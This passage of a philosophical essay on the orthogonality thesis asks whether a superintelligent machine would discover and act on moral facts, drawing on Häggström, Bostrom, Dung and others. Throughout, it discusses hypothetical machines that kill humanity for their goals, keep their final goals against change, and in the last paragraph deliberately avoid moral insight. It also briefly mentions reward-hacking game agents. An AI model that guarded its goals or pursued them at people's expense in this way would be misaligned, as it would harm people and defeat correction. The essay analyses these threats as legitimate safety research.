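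The answer depends on what "bad" means. Häggström first suggests that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged, the claim that it has negative utility is false.

A believer in objective morality would say that this changes the subject, so the claim needs another meaning. It might mean that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the total amount of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could easily agree with either claim and still kill everyone, because it cares about Go and not about commandments or pleasure.

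The same distinction explains why a machine might examine its final goal and keep it. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make a million clips by keeping its goal and a thousand by changing it, it will keep its goal. It has reflected on the question, understood both options and made no mistake about either.

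A paperclip maximiser would change its goal if doing so produced more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips for ever if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts and rewrites its goal. In Bostrom's more ordinary case, an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will be willing to deal with it.

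Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes change their minds about what is worth pursuing. Dung suggests that our final goals may be more like the drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise. If so, a banker who becomes a nurse has changed her plans but perhaps not her final goals. This is possible, but it risks making the claim that final goals are stable impossible to test, since we could redescribe any apparent change of final goal as a change of means.

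Häggström's own argument has a similar weakness. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant machine couldn't see past paperclips, he answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible. That assumption is false if moral facts can change the goals of anyone who understands them.

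### What moral facts would have to do

For moral facts to change a superintelligence's goals, according to Häggström, three disputed doctrines would all have to be true:

- **Moral realism.** There are objective moral truths.
- **Moral cognitivism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are. (Philosophers usually use this term for the view that moral statements express beliefs, which can be true or false. Häggström needs the stronger claim.)
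- **Moral internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires will act accordingly.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. From these figures alone, the proportion who favour both could be from about 7 to 41 per cent. It would be about 27 per cent if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make it lower.

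Many internalists also hold views too weak to help. Some think that a moral judgement motivates people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others think that it always provides some motivation, but that stronger motives can defeat it, so the machine could act against its own judgement, as the smoker does.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the argument depends heavily on what counts as a "genuine moral agent". A machine that knew every moral truth and ignored them all might not qualify, and we would still have to deal with it.

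Even if the full Tall Order were met, a machine with no moral blind spot might be as deadly as one that cared only about paperclips. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's later book that considers what would happen if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which we would keep the Milky Way and give up almost everything else.

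Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but gives it some chance. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent when it is false and zero when it is true, a 20 per cent chance that it is true makes the overall risk 8 per cent. There are also intermediate possibilities. Armstrong suggested to him that orthogonality allows a machine's goals to end up almost anywhere, while the Tall Order allows only one endpoint. There might instead be several endpoints, with a machine's starting point determining which one it reaches.

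### Would good general reasoning extend to morality?

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues that a superintelligence would probably discover moral facts. Planning is only one part of reasoning, and a machine that reasons well in general should reason well about ethics too. On this view, we have no more reason to expect it to be rational about everything except ethics than about everything except black holes. It would also have to know a great deal of mathematics to take over the world, and if it could discover abstract truths about numbers, it could presumably discover abstract truths about value.

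Bostrom's defenders often answer that we can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can just as easily imagine a brilliant reasoner whose only mistake is denying evolution. A few clever people do deny it, but we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to.

This is a fair point about what to expect, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's claim about what is possible. Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism an 85 per cent chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis only about 50 per cent.

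The comparison with mathematics is also weak in one respect, because a machine that gets its calculus wrong builds bridges that fall down, whereas being wrong about whether paperclips are worth making doesn't affect the paperclips it builds. Developers can train a machine to give the moral answers they approve of, but this teaches it what they approve of, which may not be what is right.

Reflection might still be enough without feedback. One reader of the post objected that reasoning only makes our beliefs more coherent, and that there may be many coherent moral outlooks, with no way to tell which is true. A machine that started with the wrong moral beliefs would then become more consistent without getting closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning also lets us see new truths, as when someone reflects on a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays and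 realises that this is irrational. They disagree about how anyone comes to know a moral fact, and making the reasoner more intelligent doesn't resolve this.

There is a little evidence that morality and other kinds of reasoning are connected in people. Dung cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. If Railton is right, developers might find it hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities.

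Dung replies that this would show that a superintelligence is good at moral reasoning, not that it cares about the results. He also points out that developers already train AI systems to pursue very different rewards, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles endlessly because doing so earned points. But these are narrow systems, and he leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs.

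### Goals whose meaning the agent has to discover

Most of these arguments are about machines with goals like making paperclips or winning at Go, where success is easy to define. The forum post *A testable approach to AI value alignment* considers goals that are harder to define, such as "improve human wellbeing" or "maximise long-term economic productivity for humanity". These goals name properties of the world, and an agent has to investigate to find out what they involve. The post accepts that an AI can have any final goal, but argues that a rational AI can't have just any belief about what its goal refers to.

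Suppose someone tells a machine to maximise humanity's long-term productivity, and it considers slavery. The post suggests that the machine would find good reasons to reject it: cooperation beats coercion in the long run, people everywhere want autonomy, and societies that depend on forced labour are unstable. The machine would respect people's freedom because it understood its original goal, without needing a new one.

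This is the most convincing form of the overlap argument, because a machine that misunderstands its own goal will be bad at achieving it. Unlike the three-premise argument, it doesn't require moral facts to be motivating, since the machine already aims at whatever its goal refers to.

But the reasoning in the example relies on facts about economics, psychology and history. If the machine found that forced labour would permanently raise output by 1 per cent, the same reasoning would lead it to recommend slavery. A machine could understand its goal perfectly and still not know that slavery is wrong.

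Some goals may also refer to nothing definite. Two machines might agree on every fact about human psychology, while one takes "wellbeing" to mean pleasure and the other takes it to mean getting what you want. Unless there is a further fact about what wellbeing is, neither machine is missing a fact.

The argument also assumes that the machine's goal is the one in the instruction. If training has instead given it the goal of raising a particular statistic, it doesn't need to ask what productivity really involves, any more than a paperclip maximiser does.

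The post proposes a test of its prediction that more intelligent models will increasingly agree on ethical conclusions when they reason about such goals, even without moral material in their training data. The test would be informative, but almost any large collection of human writing is full of moral opinion, so it would be very hard to remove it all and still have a capable model.

### Which of these disputes are about blind spots?

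Three hypothetical machines behave identically and turn everyone into paperclips. The first exists in a universe with moral facts but can't grasp them. The second knows every moral fact but doesn't care. The third exists in a universe without moral facts.

The machine that can't grasp moral facts has a blind spot, because correcting it would make the machine's view of the world more accurate. The machine in the universe without moral facts has no blind spot, because there are no moral facts for it to miss. The machine that knows but doesn't care has an odd preference, unless strong internalists are right. In that case it doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, and it may not be a separate case. We can't tell from the machines' behavior which of them has a blind spot, so this dispute belongs to metaethics.

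| Dispute | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|
| Are there moral facts, and does grasping them motivate? | Metaethics |
| Can reasoning alone discover them? | Metaethics, and how we know anything |
| Does predicting people require more than knowing what they believe about morality? | Blind spots |
| Would a general reasoner be likely to have a gap about ethics? | Both |
| Can an agent pursue a goal well if it misunderstands what the goal refers to? | Blind spots |

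Faulty moral reasoning can be a blind spot even if there are no objective moral facts. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that we can require an AI to be capable of moral reasoning without first deciding whether moral statements are true in any robust sense. Whatever morality turns out to be, a machine reasons badly if it accepts that everyone should keep their promises and agrees that it has made one, but fails to conclude that it should keep it.

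If moral facts exist and motivate whoever grasps them, the critics' own test has the awkward result that moral blindness can help a machine achieve its goal. Suppose a morally blind machine built to make paperclips would make a million, but would stop at 10,000 to avoid harming anyone if it could grasp moral facts. Its blindness then lets it make 990,000 more paperclips.

A superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and doesn't grasp moral facts might still learn from reading philosophers that creatures who grasp them tend to lose interest in paperclips, just as we can learn that a drug makes people sleepy without taking it. It would then have the same reason to avoid moral insight that Gandhi would have for refusing a pill that would make him want to kill.
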